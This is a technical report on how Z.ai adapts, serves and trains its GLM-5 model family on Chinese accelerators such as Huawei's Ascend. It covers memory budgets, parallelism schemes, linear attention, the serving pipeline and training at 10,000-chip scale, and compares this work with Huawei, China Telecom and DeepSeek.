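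Two features help the engines reuse stored results. RadixCache shares them among requests that begin with the same text, such as a coding assistant's standing instructions. Prefix Cache moves some of the results to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but more plentiful than HBM.

How the engine divides the model among chips also affects memory use. In tensor parallelism, the chips split each layer, including its attention heads. But all the heads in GLM-5 share one compressed KV cache, so each chip normally needs its own copy. An A3 contains 16 dies, which the software treats as separate accelerators. With a copy on every die, one conversation of 200,000 tokens would take nearly 300 gigabytes instead of 18, and the 4-bit version would leave room for only two such conversations.

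Z.ai therefore combined data parallelism for attention with expert parallelism for the experts. Different groups of dies handle attention for different users and store only those users' caches, while the experts remain spread across all the dies. In vLLM's guide, the setup for quick answers uses tensor parallelism across all 16 dies, and the setup for high throughput uses more data parallelism.

The dies still have to exchange results through an operation called AllReduce, which adds up their partial results and gives each die the total. FlashComm splits this into two stages. Each die first receives the total for one slice of the data, and then the dies share the finished slices. The dies can do other calculations between and during these exchanges, which hides some of the delay. According to vLLM's guide, this mainly helps prefill.

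Multi-token prediction (MTP) helps decode by having a small draft component guess the next few tokens, which the full model then checks in one step. vLLM's settings for GLM-5 use three guesses, so the model processes four tokens at a time and fills four rows of the 16-row matrix unit instead of one. Wrong guesses waste some of this work. In GLM-5.2, the draft component can reuse the indexer's selection for later guesses, which made its steps up to 1.9 times more efficient on long texts, according to LMSYS.

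Some features don't work together. GLM-5's draft component can't use graph replay on Ascend, so its kernels launch one by one. According to vLLM's guide, two fused operators for communication between experts don't work with MTP, but several of the guide's sample commands turn on both MTP and the setting for fused communication. The plugin may automatically choose a compatible operator in these cases, but a user would have to test this or read the code to find out.

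### What Z.ai achieved

Z.ai reports that after these changes, one Chinese machine performed comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and cut the cost of processing long sequences by 50%. Neither claim is precise enough to check. Z.ai does not specify the foreign chips, the number format, the length of the texts or the number of users. "Performance" could mean total tokens per second or the speed for one user. Z.ai does not explain how it calculated the cost, or say whether the 50% saving is relative to the foreign machines or to its own software before the changes.

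Even the phrase "dual-GPU" is unclear. Z.ai probably meant two machines, each with several GPUs, because two H100s have only 160 gigabytes of memory, too little for GLM-5 even at 4 bits. A typical H100 machine has eight GPUs and 640 gigabytes, which is too little for the 8-bit version of GLM-5, so that version needs two.

If this was the comparison, it mainly reflects memory capacity. An A3 with eight 910Cs has about 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of two such H100 machines and slightly less than half their memory bandwidth, so it could match their total output only by using its hardware more than twice as efficiently. It could more easily match their speed for a single user, because two machines lose time communicating over a network. The 50% saving may then just reflect the use of one machine instead of two.

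SGLang supported GLM-5 on Ascend from the day the model was released, and did the same for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.2, the developers released the Ascend software before merging the code into SGLang's main version, so early users had to rely on daily test builds.

### What users run into

A July 2026 study by Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is an independent account of such a move. Yu ran two models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. One was an 8-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded the answers of other language models. The other combined the same model with an image-processing component. Yu didn't test GLM-5, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, like GLM-5, uses sparse attention, a mixture of experts and multi-token prediction.

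Both models eventually worked. When Yu made the image model answer directly, it scored at least as well on two benchmarks as it had in its original software. But to get these results, Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend. Many of the defects came from combining features that the developers apparently had not tested together. For example, the plugin allocated memory for sparse attention only when it recognized a text model, so the image model started normally and then crashed on its first real request.

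Errors that didn't cause a crash were harder to find. Yu split the image model into two stages on different groups of devices. The plugin merged several streams of data between the stages instead of keeping them separate, which corrupted the model's output without an error message. Yu recommends comparing results with a trusted version layer by layer, because a model can launch successfully without working correctly.

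Other faults appeared only under sustained load. Matrix and vector cores occasionally tried to access out-of-range memory addresses, and the service stopped. The error codes did not show which operation was responsible. Yu set up a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

Speed was also a problem. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, requests queued up, total throughput fell, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Yu describes these measurements as rough, so they are better evidence of a bottleneck than of its exact size.

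The table compares Yu's eight types of problem with the work that Z.ai and the engines' developers have published for GLM-5.

| Problem in Yu's study | Relevant work on GLM-5 | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in support for new model designs | Custom kernels for sparse attention | Yes, for GLM-5 as a text model |
| Errors when splitting a model in several ways | 4-bit experts, which let the model fit on one machine | Partly; larger services still combine several methods |
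| Core faults under load | None published | No |
| Immature graph replay | Graph replay for decode only | Partly |
| Unstable multi-token prediction | Settings for GLM-5 with three guesses | Partly; some combinations are restricted |
| Low throughput with many requests | Asynchronous scheduling, data parallelism for attention | Unclear without load tests |
| Frequent restarts and unclear error messages | None published | No |
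| Fixes that work with only one software version | Ready-made software packages | Partly |

Z.ai's methods therefore address speed and memory much more than reliability. Its description of the Ascend adaptation doesn't include any tools for handling faults, though the company may well have some, since it has to keep a public service running.

Yu's results may also make the current software look worse than it is. They come from one machine and the 0.13 series of vLLM-Ascend. GLM-5 needs version 0.17 or later, and the developers may have fixed some of the defects by then. Yu also chose difficult cases. FlashComm, for example, failed only with the image model, because it split up the text data but not the image data. GLM-5 handles only text, so it avoids this problem. Z.ai's newer models GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4 accept images, so they could have similar problems.

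The newer models also need fresh testing on each kind of chip. vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash* guide covers Huawei's 950PR, but the developers have tested that setup only on one machine with eight chips.

### Six other chipmakers and XCore Sigma

Z.ai has not described its work on the six other chipmakers' platforms in as much detail. Some platforms probably took more work than others. Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon offer programming platforms that resemble those for conventional GPUs, so developers can reuse more of their existing code. Cambricon's and Enflame's chip designs and programming tools, like Huawei's, differ more from Nvidia's.

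The Kunlun P800, from Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin, is the only other chip with a public account of how GLM was adapted to it. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin* describes an approach much like the one for Ascend, with a plugin for vLLM, 8-bit quantization and tensor parallelism. Baidu's engineers had the adaptation ready on the day GLM-5 was released. Z.ai evidently shares this work with chipmakers, which have their own reasons to support a popular model.

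If each of the seven platforms needed its own versions of the three fused kernels, engineers would still have to write 21 kernels for one model and revise them whenever the model or the chips changed.

A compiler could reduce this work by producing kernels for several chips from one description. This is probably why Z.ai bought XCore Sigma (中科加禾), a purchase it completed on 21 July 2026. 钛媒体 reported that XCore Sigma came out of the compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. Chang reported that it makes compilers, runtimes and inference engines that help customers use chips from different makers.

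The deal appears to be for a majority stake in XCore Sigma rather than the whole company. Securities Times' *智谱收购AI异构算力软件供应商中科加禾60%股权*, citing business registration data, reports that a Z.ai affiliate became the largest shareholder with about 60% and that 15 earlier shareholders left. XCore Sigma was three years old at the time.

The purchase came five months after GLM-5's release, so it doesn't explain that model's support for Chinese chips unless the two companies had already worked together. It's also uncertain how much the purchase will help in the future, because engineers may still have to write the fastest attention kernels by hand. A compiler can handle routine operations on many chips, but those kernels depend on details such as the size of a core's buffer and how its matrix and vector units exchange data.

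AI systems could take over some of this work. *AscendCraft* and *CANNBot-CAKE* present methods for generating Ascend kernels automatically, and Gao and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure how good such kernels are.

Tuning can keep improving a model's performance after it first runs on a chip. Z.ai reported in August that it had tripled the performance of GLM-5.3-Flash on its cluster of Chinese chips compared with its first working version, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (Li, 2026).

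## How does Z.ai serve one model across tens of thousands of memory-limited chips?

Z.ai almost certainly runs many copies of GLM-5.3-Flash, each on its own group of chips, and divides requests among them. Serving enough users at once on each group is difficult because long conversations fill a chip's memory well before they use its full computing speed. Z.ai designed the model to store less data for each token, and its serving engine saves more memory but requires extra calculation and communication.

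### Why memory runs out first

GLM-5.2 raised the longest text a GLM model can handle from 200,000 to one million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. The KV cache grows in proportion. If GLM-5.3 has the same 80 layers and compressed cache as GLM-5, each token takes

80 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 92,160 bytes.

A conversation of 10,000 tokens then needs 0.9 gigabytes of memory, one of 100,000 needs 9.2, and one of a million needs 92. The longest would not fit on a 64-gigabyte Ascend 910B, even if the chip held nothing else.

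A server with eight Ascend 910Cs has about 280 gigabytes of memory left after loading the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3. That can hold about 300 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, 30 of 100,000, or three of a million.

With so few users, decode spends far more time reading parameters than calculating, so the arithmetic units sit idle. On a 910C, an operator would have to process more than 200 tokens together for GLM-5's arithmetic to take as long as the reading, and three users can't supply that many. The essay *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* also argues that less memory on the 910C forces smaller batches, which make decode inefficient.

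Larger batches don't reduce the time spent reading the cache for each user, because each user has a different cache. If attention used the whole cache, every new token in a million-token conversation would require reading 92 gigabytes, which would take 29 milliseconds at a 910C's bandwidth. Sparse attention avoids most of this by reading only the selected tokens. But the cache still has to store every token, and the indexer still has to check a key for each one.

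### A model with a smaller cache

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters in 45 layers and uses 18 billion of them for each token. GLM-4.5 was similar in total size but had 92 layers and 32 billion active parameters. The new model's router sends each token to 8 of 288 experts, according to vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*. With fewer active parameters, the chips read less data from memory at each decode step.

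The attention layers changed more. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 11 layers with the sparse attention used in earlier GLM-5 models and 34 with linear attention. The linear type is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which comes from Moonshot's Kimi models.

A linear-attention layer doesn't keep a list of earlier tokens. It keeps a matrix S of fixed size, called the recurrent state, and updates it with every token:

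S_new = αS_old + ukᵀ, where u = β(v − αS_old k).

Here k is the token's key and v is its value. The product αS_old k is the value the state already holds for this key, so u is a correction that moves the stored value toward the new one. The number β sets the strength of the correction, and α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. KDA uses a different α for each part of the state. The layer multiplies the new state by the token's query to produce its output.

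The state stays the same size however long the text is, so it can't preserve every detail of a long one. A model with only linear attention may therefore fail to recall an exact name or line of code. The 11 sparse layers compensate because they keep a cache entry for every token and can look up the relevant ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar mix of 69 KDA layers and 24 others, according to LMSYS, but those 24 attend to all earlier tokens.

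Z.ai also reduced the indexer's work with IndexPool, which merges every four index keys into one weighted average. For a text of a million tokens, each sparse layer then has 250,000 keys to check. If a key takes 128 bytes, the 11 layers read about 0.35 gigabytes of keys for each new token instead of 1.4. However, the indexer may miss a relevant token if it is averaged with three irrelevant ones.

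Z.ai reports that, on average per layer, GLM-5.3-Flash has a cache 4.4 times smaller than GLM-5.3's and needs 3.0 times less attention computation per head. Most of the cache reduction comes from having only 11 of 45 layers with a cache that grows, which alone gives a factor of 4.1. Because GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer layers, a whole conversation should take about 7.9 times less memory (4.44 × 80/45), or roughly 12 kilobytes per token instead of 92.

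Figures from vLLM support this estimate. On four AMD accelerators, switching from 8-bit to 16-bit parameters uses about 82 gigabytes more memory per chip and reduces cache capacity from 14.92 million to 8.87 million tokens. Dividing the added memory by the lost capacity gives about 14 kilobytes per token, if each chip keeps a full copy of the cache.

The table shows how the smaller cache affects a server with eight 910Cs, 8-bit parameters and a 16-bit cache stored only once. Z.ai has not given the size of the recurrent states, so the table assumes 4 mebibytes per layer, the figure in *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) for a model from Nvidia. At that size, the 34 states would take 0.14 gigabytes per user.

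| Length of conversation | GLM-5.3: memory per user | GLM-5.3: users per server | GLM-5.3-Flash: memory per user | GLM-5.3-Flash: users per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 300 | 0.26 GB | 2,700 |
| 100,000 tokens | 9.2 GB | 30 | 1.3 GB | 540 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 92 GB | 3 | 11.8 GB | 59 |

These are upper limits, since the engine also needs memory for intermediate results. Some of the improvement comes from the smaller model, which leaves 704 gigabytes free instead of 280.

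According to Z.ai, the smaller design did not reduce quality much, and the base model remains competitive with GLM-5's on most benchmarks. But Z.ai also improved the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new attention layers. The cache is still slightly larger per layer than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Other Chinese developers are also designing models around scarce memory. MiniMax's M4 uses only about 0.2% of the data in its attention calculations and draws on solid-state drives during computation, as Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

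### The serving engine

Z.ai built its engine for GLM-5.3-Flash on SGLang. The company says it generally does more computation or communication to use less memory bandwidth, and it lists five techniques.

| Technique | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism within a server | Memory and bandwidth on each chip | Communication between chips |
| ReplaySSM | Bandwidth, and memory when the model checks guessed tokens | Extra arithmetic and a small buffer |
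| W8A8 quantization | Memory, bandwidth and computing time | Precision |
| Cache in INT8, FP8 and BF16 | Memory and bandwidth | Precision and conversion work |
| Layer Split | Memory on each chip | Communication between chips |

**Tensor parallelism** suits linear attention better than GLM-5's compressed attention, which leaves a full copy of the cache on each chip. In linear attention, every head has its own state, so eight chips can each take an eighth of the heads and store and read only an eighth of the states. The chips then have to combine their results, which is fastest within a single server.

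Z.ai splits the "LM head" in the same way. This final part of the model scores each of the 154,880 tokens in GLM-5.2's vocabulary. Without the split, each chip would have to store the whole LM head and read it at every step.

**ReplaySSM** reduces the memory traffic that the recurrent states cause. Normally, a chip reads each state from memory, updates it and writes it back for every new token. According to the method's blog post, *ReplaySSM*, the chip does only about one arithmetic operation per byte moved, while an Nvidia H100 can do about 300.

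With ReplaySSM, the chip writes the full state only occasionally, as a checkpoint. In between, it saves each token's key k and correction u in a small buffer. It can calculate the layer's output for the current query q without building the new state:

output = γS_checkpoint q + Σⱼ γⱼuⱼ(kⱼ · q).

γ accounts for fading since the checkpoint, and γⱼ for fading since token j. Each product kⱼ · q is a single number, so the sum takes little computation. After 16 tokens, the chip adds the buffered corrections to the checkpoint, writes the result to memory and empties the buffer.

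The chip still reads the checkpoint for every token, but it avoids 15 of every 16 writes. For one head with a state of 128 by 128 numbers at 4 bytes each, the chip moves about 132 kilobytes per token with the usual method and 75 with ReplaySSM, according to the blog post's formulas. The output is the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

The method helps even more with multi-token prediction, because the engine has to return to an earlier state whenever the full model rejects a guessed token. Standard vLLM therefore saves a copy of the state for every token it checks. With five guesses, the model checks six tokens. Under the assumption in the table above, the copies would take about 0.86 gigabytes per user, as much as the cache for 73,000 tokens of text. ReplaySSM only has to ignore the rejected tokens in its buffer.

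Liou and colleagues found that ordinary decoding ran 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast on four models at a batch size of 256. With guessed tokens, two larger models produced about 1.8 times as much output as with vLLM's standard method. The tests did not include GLM-5.3-Flash, though the paper confirms that Z.ai uses the method in production. They ran on Nvidia chips, so the gain on Chinese chips could differ. If Z.ai uses Ascend chips, checking several tokens at once should suit the hardware, because it turns some of the vector work into matrix multiplication, which Ascend chips do much faster.

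**W8A8 quantization** stores the parameters in about 320 gigabytes instead of 640. It also speeds up the arithmetic, since a 910C performs 8-bit operations almost twice as fast as 16-bit ones. GLM-5.3-Flash is small enough that Z.ai did not need the 4-bit experts it had used to fit GLM-5 on one server.

The cache uses two 8-bit formats, INT8 and FP8, and the 16-bit format BF16. Z.ai does not specify which data it keeps in which format. One reason to mix them is that rounding harms some data more than others. The chip rounds a token's cache entry once, when storing it, but it computes each new recurrent state from the last, so rounding errors can build up over a long answer.

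When Liou and colleagues stored the states in a 4-bit format, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell by an average of 13 percentage points, with the worst losses in the longest answers. With an 8-bit format, accuracy stayed within the test's normal variation. They also used a rounding method that randomly rounds up or down, so the errors partly cancel out.

The use of FP8 doesn't show which chips Z.ai uses, since chips without FP8 arithmetic, such as the Ascend 910 series, can still store numbers in that format.

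**Layer Split**, judging by its name, probably divides the cache by layer. If every chip in a group of eight kept the cache for all 11 sparse layers, a million-token conversation would take about 12 gigabytes on each. With the layers divided among the chips, each would store one or two layers, at most about 2 gigabytes. When the model reaches a layer, the chip that stores its cache has to send the others the data they need. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai already used the technique for GLM-5.2, and it helped more with longer texts.

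### One request through three pools

Z.ai divides its machines into separate pools for encoding, prefill and decode. Suppose a programmer has been working with the model for an hour, then sends a screenshot of a broken web page and asks the model to fix the page. The conversation is already 90,000 tokens long, and the new material adds 10,000.

1. **Encoding.** A machine in the encoding pool turns the screenshot into lists of numbers that the language model can process like text. Requests without images or video skip this step.
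2. **Prefill.** The prefill pool receives the encoded image and the text. If the engine still has the stored results for the first 90,000 tokens, it only has to process the 10,000 new ones. It produces their cache entries, the updated recurrent states and the first token of the answer.
3. **Transfer.** The cache and the states move to a machine in the decode pool. At 16 bits, they take about 1.3 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in about 26 milliseconds.
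4. **Decode.** The decode machine adds the request to a batch with other users' requests and generates the rest of the answer, token by token. It then frees the memory or keeps the results for the programmer's next message.

Linear attention makes it harder to reuse stored results in step 2. With an ordinary cache, the engine can keep the entries up to the point where two texts diverge and drop the rest. Linear attention's recurrent state can't be shortened this way, as PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) explains, so the engine has to save copies of the state at chosen points in the text and resume from one of them.

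Separate pools prevent long prompts from interrupting other users' answers. If the stored results were missing, the prefill machine would have to process all 100,000 tokens. This would take eight 910Cs about a second at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, not counting attention. If the same machine also handled decode, all its other users' answers might freeze for that second. An engine can instead process the prompt in smaller pieces, but each piece still slows the answers a little.

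The split also lets Z.ai adjust to changes in demand. For example, suppose one server can process 100,000 prompt tokens or generate 10,000 answer tokens per second, and 100 requests arrive every second.

| Type of work | New prompt tokens per request | Answer tokens per request | Prefill servers needed | Decode servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a large codebase | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
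| Solving a hard problem from a short prompt | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 50 |

When programmers start sending more code, Z.ai can add servers to the prefill pool without changing how decode works. A rush of long prompts makes new users wait longer for their first token, but answers already in progress continue at the same speed. A rush of images mainly affects the encoding pool. But the operator has to reassign servers as demand changes. With 50 servers fixed in prefill and 10 in decode, the second type of work would leave 49 prefill servers idle while users waited for the 10 decode servers.

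Splitting the work can cause new problems. In vLLM's setup for GLM-5.3-Flash, the prefill and decode pools must use the same memory layout for the cache and predict the same number of tokens ahead. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a similar problem with GLM-5.2 on 24 Nvidia B300s, where small mismatches between parts of the system produced mixed batches that ran on a slower path. Fixing this cut the average time per token from about 40 to 22 milliseconds, more than any other change.

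### From one group to tens of thousands of chips

Z.ai has not published the size of its groups. A setup that vLLM lists as tested on Ascend 910Bs, which is separate from Z.ai's own engine, gives an idea of how small a complete group can be. It uses 32 chips in four servers, two for prefill and two for decode. During prefill, the eight chips in each server split one prompt. During decode, the 16 chips work in eight pairs, and each pair serves its own users. A cluster of 100,000 chips could hold about 3,100 groups of this size.

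Larger groups of chips use memory more efficiently because each group needs only one copy of the parameters. That copy would fill 31% of the memory on 16 chips with 64 gigabytes each, and only 3% on 160 chips, leaving more room for users' conversations. But in a larger group, tokens have to travel between more chips to reach their experts, and a fault can interrupt more users at once. Z.ai mentions a high-bandwidth network between its chips, which larger groups would need.

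Adding more groups of chips is comparatively easy because the groups don't have to exchange data while answering. The main complication is that a scheduler has to send each returning user to a group that can reach the stored results from their earlier messages. Otherwise, the model must process the whole conversation again.

### The GLM-5.3 agent and the threefold gain

Z.ai's engineers built this system with help from an agent based on GLM-5.3. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run programs and read the results. According to Z.ai, this agent helped write and optimize kernels, find performance bottlenecks and improve other parts of the serving software.

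Kernel work suits an agent because a computer can check much of it. The agent can run a new kernel, compare its output with that of a slow but trusted version, time it and try again. Such tests can still miss faults that appear only under heavy load or when several features run together, like those Yu found in vLLM-Ascend.

Z.ai calls this a feedback loop in which the model helped optimize the system that serves it. That is a slight exaggeration, since GLM-5.3 was working on the engine for a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai made a stronger claim in September, when it published a report with "recursive self-improvement" in its title. The August description presents the agent as an assistant to human engineers and doesn't separate its contribution from theirs.

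The threefold gain compares the finished engine with Z.ai's first version on the same hardware. A first version is often slow because engineers work on correctness before speed. If this one used 16-bit parameters, switching to 8 bits could have nearly doubled decode speed, and ReplaySSM could have raised it by up to about another 50%. Those two changes would account for most of the gain. But Z.ai has not described the first version, and "end-to-end serving performance" could mean total output or speed per user. The claim is believable, but it doesn't show how close the engine comes to the chips' limits.

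### CloudMatrix384 and DeepInfer

Zuo and colleagues describe Huawei's serving system for CloudMatrix384, which also has three pools. Two handle prefill and decode, as at Z.ai, but the third stores results instead of encoding images. It combines the ordinary memory of many servers, and all 384 chips can reach it over the same fast network, so the scheduler can send a returning user to any free prefill machine.

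CloudMatrix384 also spreads its experts much further than vLLM's 32-chip setup does. In the test with DeepSeek-R1, the decode group used 320 dies with one expert on each, so a die reads only one expert's parameters per layer and can use them for many users' tokens. But almost every token crosses the network in almost every layer. Z.ai could use a similar arrangement if its chips have a network as fast as Huawei's.

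DeepSeek's engine, DeepInfer, is newer. DeepSeek first released it on 20 October 2026 with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek published the version it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend. TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports that this version has improved kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling.

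DeepSeek's operating data suggest that reusing stored results is as important as fast chips. The average prompt was about 98,000 tokens long, yet half of all requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds. Eight 910Cs would need about a second to process a prompt that long with a model the size of GLM-5.3-Flash, by the estimate above. DeepSeek had probably already cached most of the typical prompt, though it may also have used newer chips or more chips per prompt.

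Outside engineers can inspect and test DeepInfer's code. Z.ai's August description of its own engine lists the techniques but includes no code or separate measurements for each one. DeepInfer appeared too late to have influenced the engine Z.ai used in August, but Z.ai can now borrow from it.

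## What does training at 10,000-chip scale involve, and how well does it work on Chinese chips?

Chinese developers have trained several large models on clusters of 8,000 or more Chinese chips, so training at this scale works, but it appears to be a good deal slower than the chips' rated speeds suggest. At 30% of their peak speed, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would finish GLM-5's pre-training in about five weeks. The throughput Huawei measured on a model of nearly the same size implies seven to ten weeks. All of these results come from other companies' clusters, because Z.ai's account of GLM-5's pre-training describes methods but gives no speeds or failure rates.

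### Dividing one job among thousands of chips

Each training step has four parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software then measures the error in those predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates each parameter's gradient, a number that indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the error. Finally, the optimizer makes those changes.

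Training takes far more memory than serving. In a common setup, each parameter needs 14 bytes: 2 for the copy the model calculates with, 4 for a more precise copy, 4 for the gradient and 4 for the momentum, a running average of past gradients. For GLM-5's 744 billion parameters, that comes to 10.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of 82 Ascend 910Cs. The chips must also store each layer's activations until the backward pass has used them.

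Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the job.

| Method | What it divides | What the accelerators exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text | Gradients, at the end of each step |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers, into consecutive stages | Activations and their gradients, between neighboring stages |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in each layer | Tokens, on the way to their experts and back |
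| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside a layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Context parallelism | A single long text | Data about earlier tokens, for attention |

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a Huawei paper, describes how the company combined these methods to train a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend accelerators. Huawei divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and split the matrices in each stage among 8 accelerators, so 128 accelerators held one copy of everything except the experts. About 47 such groups processed different text. Huawei spread the 256 experts in each layer over 32 accelerators, eight on each.

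### Why the chips wait for each other

Pipeline parallelism leaves some accelerators idle in every step. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of text has passed through all the earlier stages, and it runs out of work again while the earlier stages finish the backward pass. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), China Telecom's technical report on its Xing 4 models, gives the example of four stages and eight pieces, which leaves the accelerators idle 27% of the time. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces idle time, as does interleaving, in which each accelerator handles two or more thin slices from different parts of the model instead of one thick slice. For Pangu Ultra MoE, interleaving reduced the idle share from 19% to 10.5%.

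Expert parallelism has a different problem, which is uneven load. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and each layer takes as long as its busiest accelerator. A developer can limit how many tokens each expert processes and drop the rest. When Huawei tried this on its 718-billion-parameter model, the router dropped about 8% of tokens. Tests on a smaller model showed that dropping tokens made the model worse, so Huawei kept every token and moved experts between accelerators to even out the load.

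Even when work is divided equally, one slow chip slows the whole cluster, because the others have to wait for its gradients. If one chip in 10,000 takes 10% longer than the rest, the cluster loses about as much throughput as if 900 chips had been switched off.

Brief delays also become more damaging as a cluster grows. If each accelerator had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a short delay in any step, a delay would affect about 5% of steps with 512 accelerators and 56% with 8,192. China Telecom found a similar pattern in its servers' CPUs, where background programs competed with the threads that send work to the accelerators. Its engineers reserved CPU cores for training and moved many background programs elsewhere. Throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

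Slow links between chips have a similar effect. Zuo and colleagues report that inside one of Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix systems, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server. But a 10,000-chip cluster needs 27 of these systems, and traffic between them uses a separate network with less bandwidth. Engineers therefore try to keep the exchanges that move the most data inside one system.

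China Telecom did this by splitting the parameters among the accelerators within each system and giving every system a full copy. The accelerators gather each layer's parameters over the fast network just before using them. Only gradients cross the slower network, while the backward pass is still running. This saved enough memory for China Telecom to drop pipeline stages altogether. In a test on 1,024 accelerators, the time per step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds.

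Huawei reduced the traffic from expert parallelism in a similar way. With eight experts per token, the usual method can send eight copies of a token between servers. Huawei's method sends three and does the rest of the sorting inside each server, where the links are faster.

### How Z.ai saved memory and hid communication

Z.ai faced the same problems with GLM-5. Most of its solutions, described in *GLM-5*, either reduce the memory each accelerator needs or keep accelerators computing while data is in transit.

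GLM-5's training used an interleaved pipeline, so each accelerator held several slices of the model. Normally, each slice needs space for a complete set of gradients. Z.ai instead divided the gradients among the accelerators that held the same slice and kept only two full-size buffers on each accelerator. While one buffer collected new gradients, the accelerators exchanged the contents of the other.

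Activations take up a lot of memory in a pipeline, because the early stages must hold them for several pieces of text before the first gradients come back. Z.ai moved these activations to the server's ordinary memory after the forward pass and fetched them shortly before the backward pass. It also discarded some and recomputed them later. Z.ai reports that moving the data added almost no time, because the transfers took place during other calculations.

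The LM head, at the end of the model, briefly raises memory use. Its scores for a text of about 200,000 tokens, with a vocabulary the size of GLM-5.2's, would take about 126 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, nearly the whole memory of a 910C. Z.ai cut the text into chunks and finished each before starting the next. It also moved part of the multi-token prediction component to the second-last pipeline stage because the last stage was running out of memory.

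To shorten the idle time in the pipeline, Z.ai changed the order of the backward pass. Each stage calculates two kinds of gradient. The earlier stage needs one kind before it can continue, but the gradients of the stage's own parameters can wait until the end of the step. Z.ai postponed calculating some of these until the stage would otherwise have been idle.

Long texts are harder to divide evenly because later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to. Z.ai reordered the texts by how much work they needed, moved attention work between accelerators and used larger groups of accelerators for longer texts. It also exchanged data within and between servers at the same time.

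These methods would be useful on any make of chip. *GLM-5* doesn't report how much time each one saved, and its chapter on pre-training infrastructure gives no MFU, chip count or time per step.

### What has to change on Ascend

The first step is to replace Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, with Huawei's HCCL. This is simple for developers who use standard functions, but the fastest way to use HCCL may be different from NCCL's. PyTorch's standard method for splitting parameters packs many of them into one large message, because a few large messages are usually more efficient than many small ones. China Telecom found that Huawei's network handled small messages well enough to send each parameter matrix separately, which saved the time spent packing and unpacking.

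Both GLM-5 and Xing 4 use the Muon optimizer, which adjusts the momentum so that an update changes a matrix about equally in all directions. It does this with repeated matrix multiplications, which suit Ascend's matrix cores. But Muon needs the whole matrix, and each accelerator holds only a piece. In a simple version, all the accelerators that share a matrix gather the pieces and do the same calculation. China Telecom instead assigned each matrix to one accelerator, which does the calculation and sends the results back. The time per step fell from 31.8 to 28.9 seconds. Z.ai removed a similar redundancy from its own version of Muon. However, a method tuned for one maker's chips may need new kernels and a new schedule on another's.

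A developer also has to choose a framework, either Huawei's MindSpore or PyTorch with an adapter. China Telecom used MindSpore, as Z.ai did for GLM-Image. Huawei itself trained Pangu Ultra MoE with Megatron, a widely used training library built on PyTorch, and MindSpeed, its own extension for Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend, describes using both MindSpeed and an Ascend version of another PyTorch library, TorchTitan. Z.ai's training engine for GLM-5's reinforcement learning already ran on PyTorch, so choosing PyTorch would let the company keep more of its code.

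The model may need fewer, wider layers to use the 910C well. The chip is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at vector work and moving data, and every layer adds some vector work and communication. China Telecom compared 60-layer and 45-layer versions of its 285-billion-parameter model, and the 45-layer version trained about 10% faster. In Huawei's simulations, a model with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66.

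GLM-5 is only slightly larger than Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE but has 80 layers rather than 61, so it would probably train less efficiently on Ascend chips than Pangu did. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 45 layers, looks much better suited to those chips.

### How a kernel can ruin a run

A replacement kernel can ruin training even if it is fast and nearly correct, as inconsistent top-k kernels did in GLM-5's reinforcement learning. Z.ai also saw a sharp drop in entropy, meaning the model's choices became far less varied, which leaves it fewer different attempts to learn from.

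The copy of GLM-5 that learned from the attempts had to select the same earlier tokens as the copy that generated the attempts. Z.ai considered recording every selection for the learning copy to reuse. But GLM-5 selects 2,048 tokens for each new token in each layer, so at 4 bytes per selection and 80 layers, the record would take about 655 kilobytes per token, seven times the size of the KV cache. Besides switching to torch.topk, Z.ai stopped updating the indexer's parameters during reinforcement learning.

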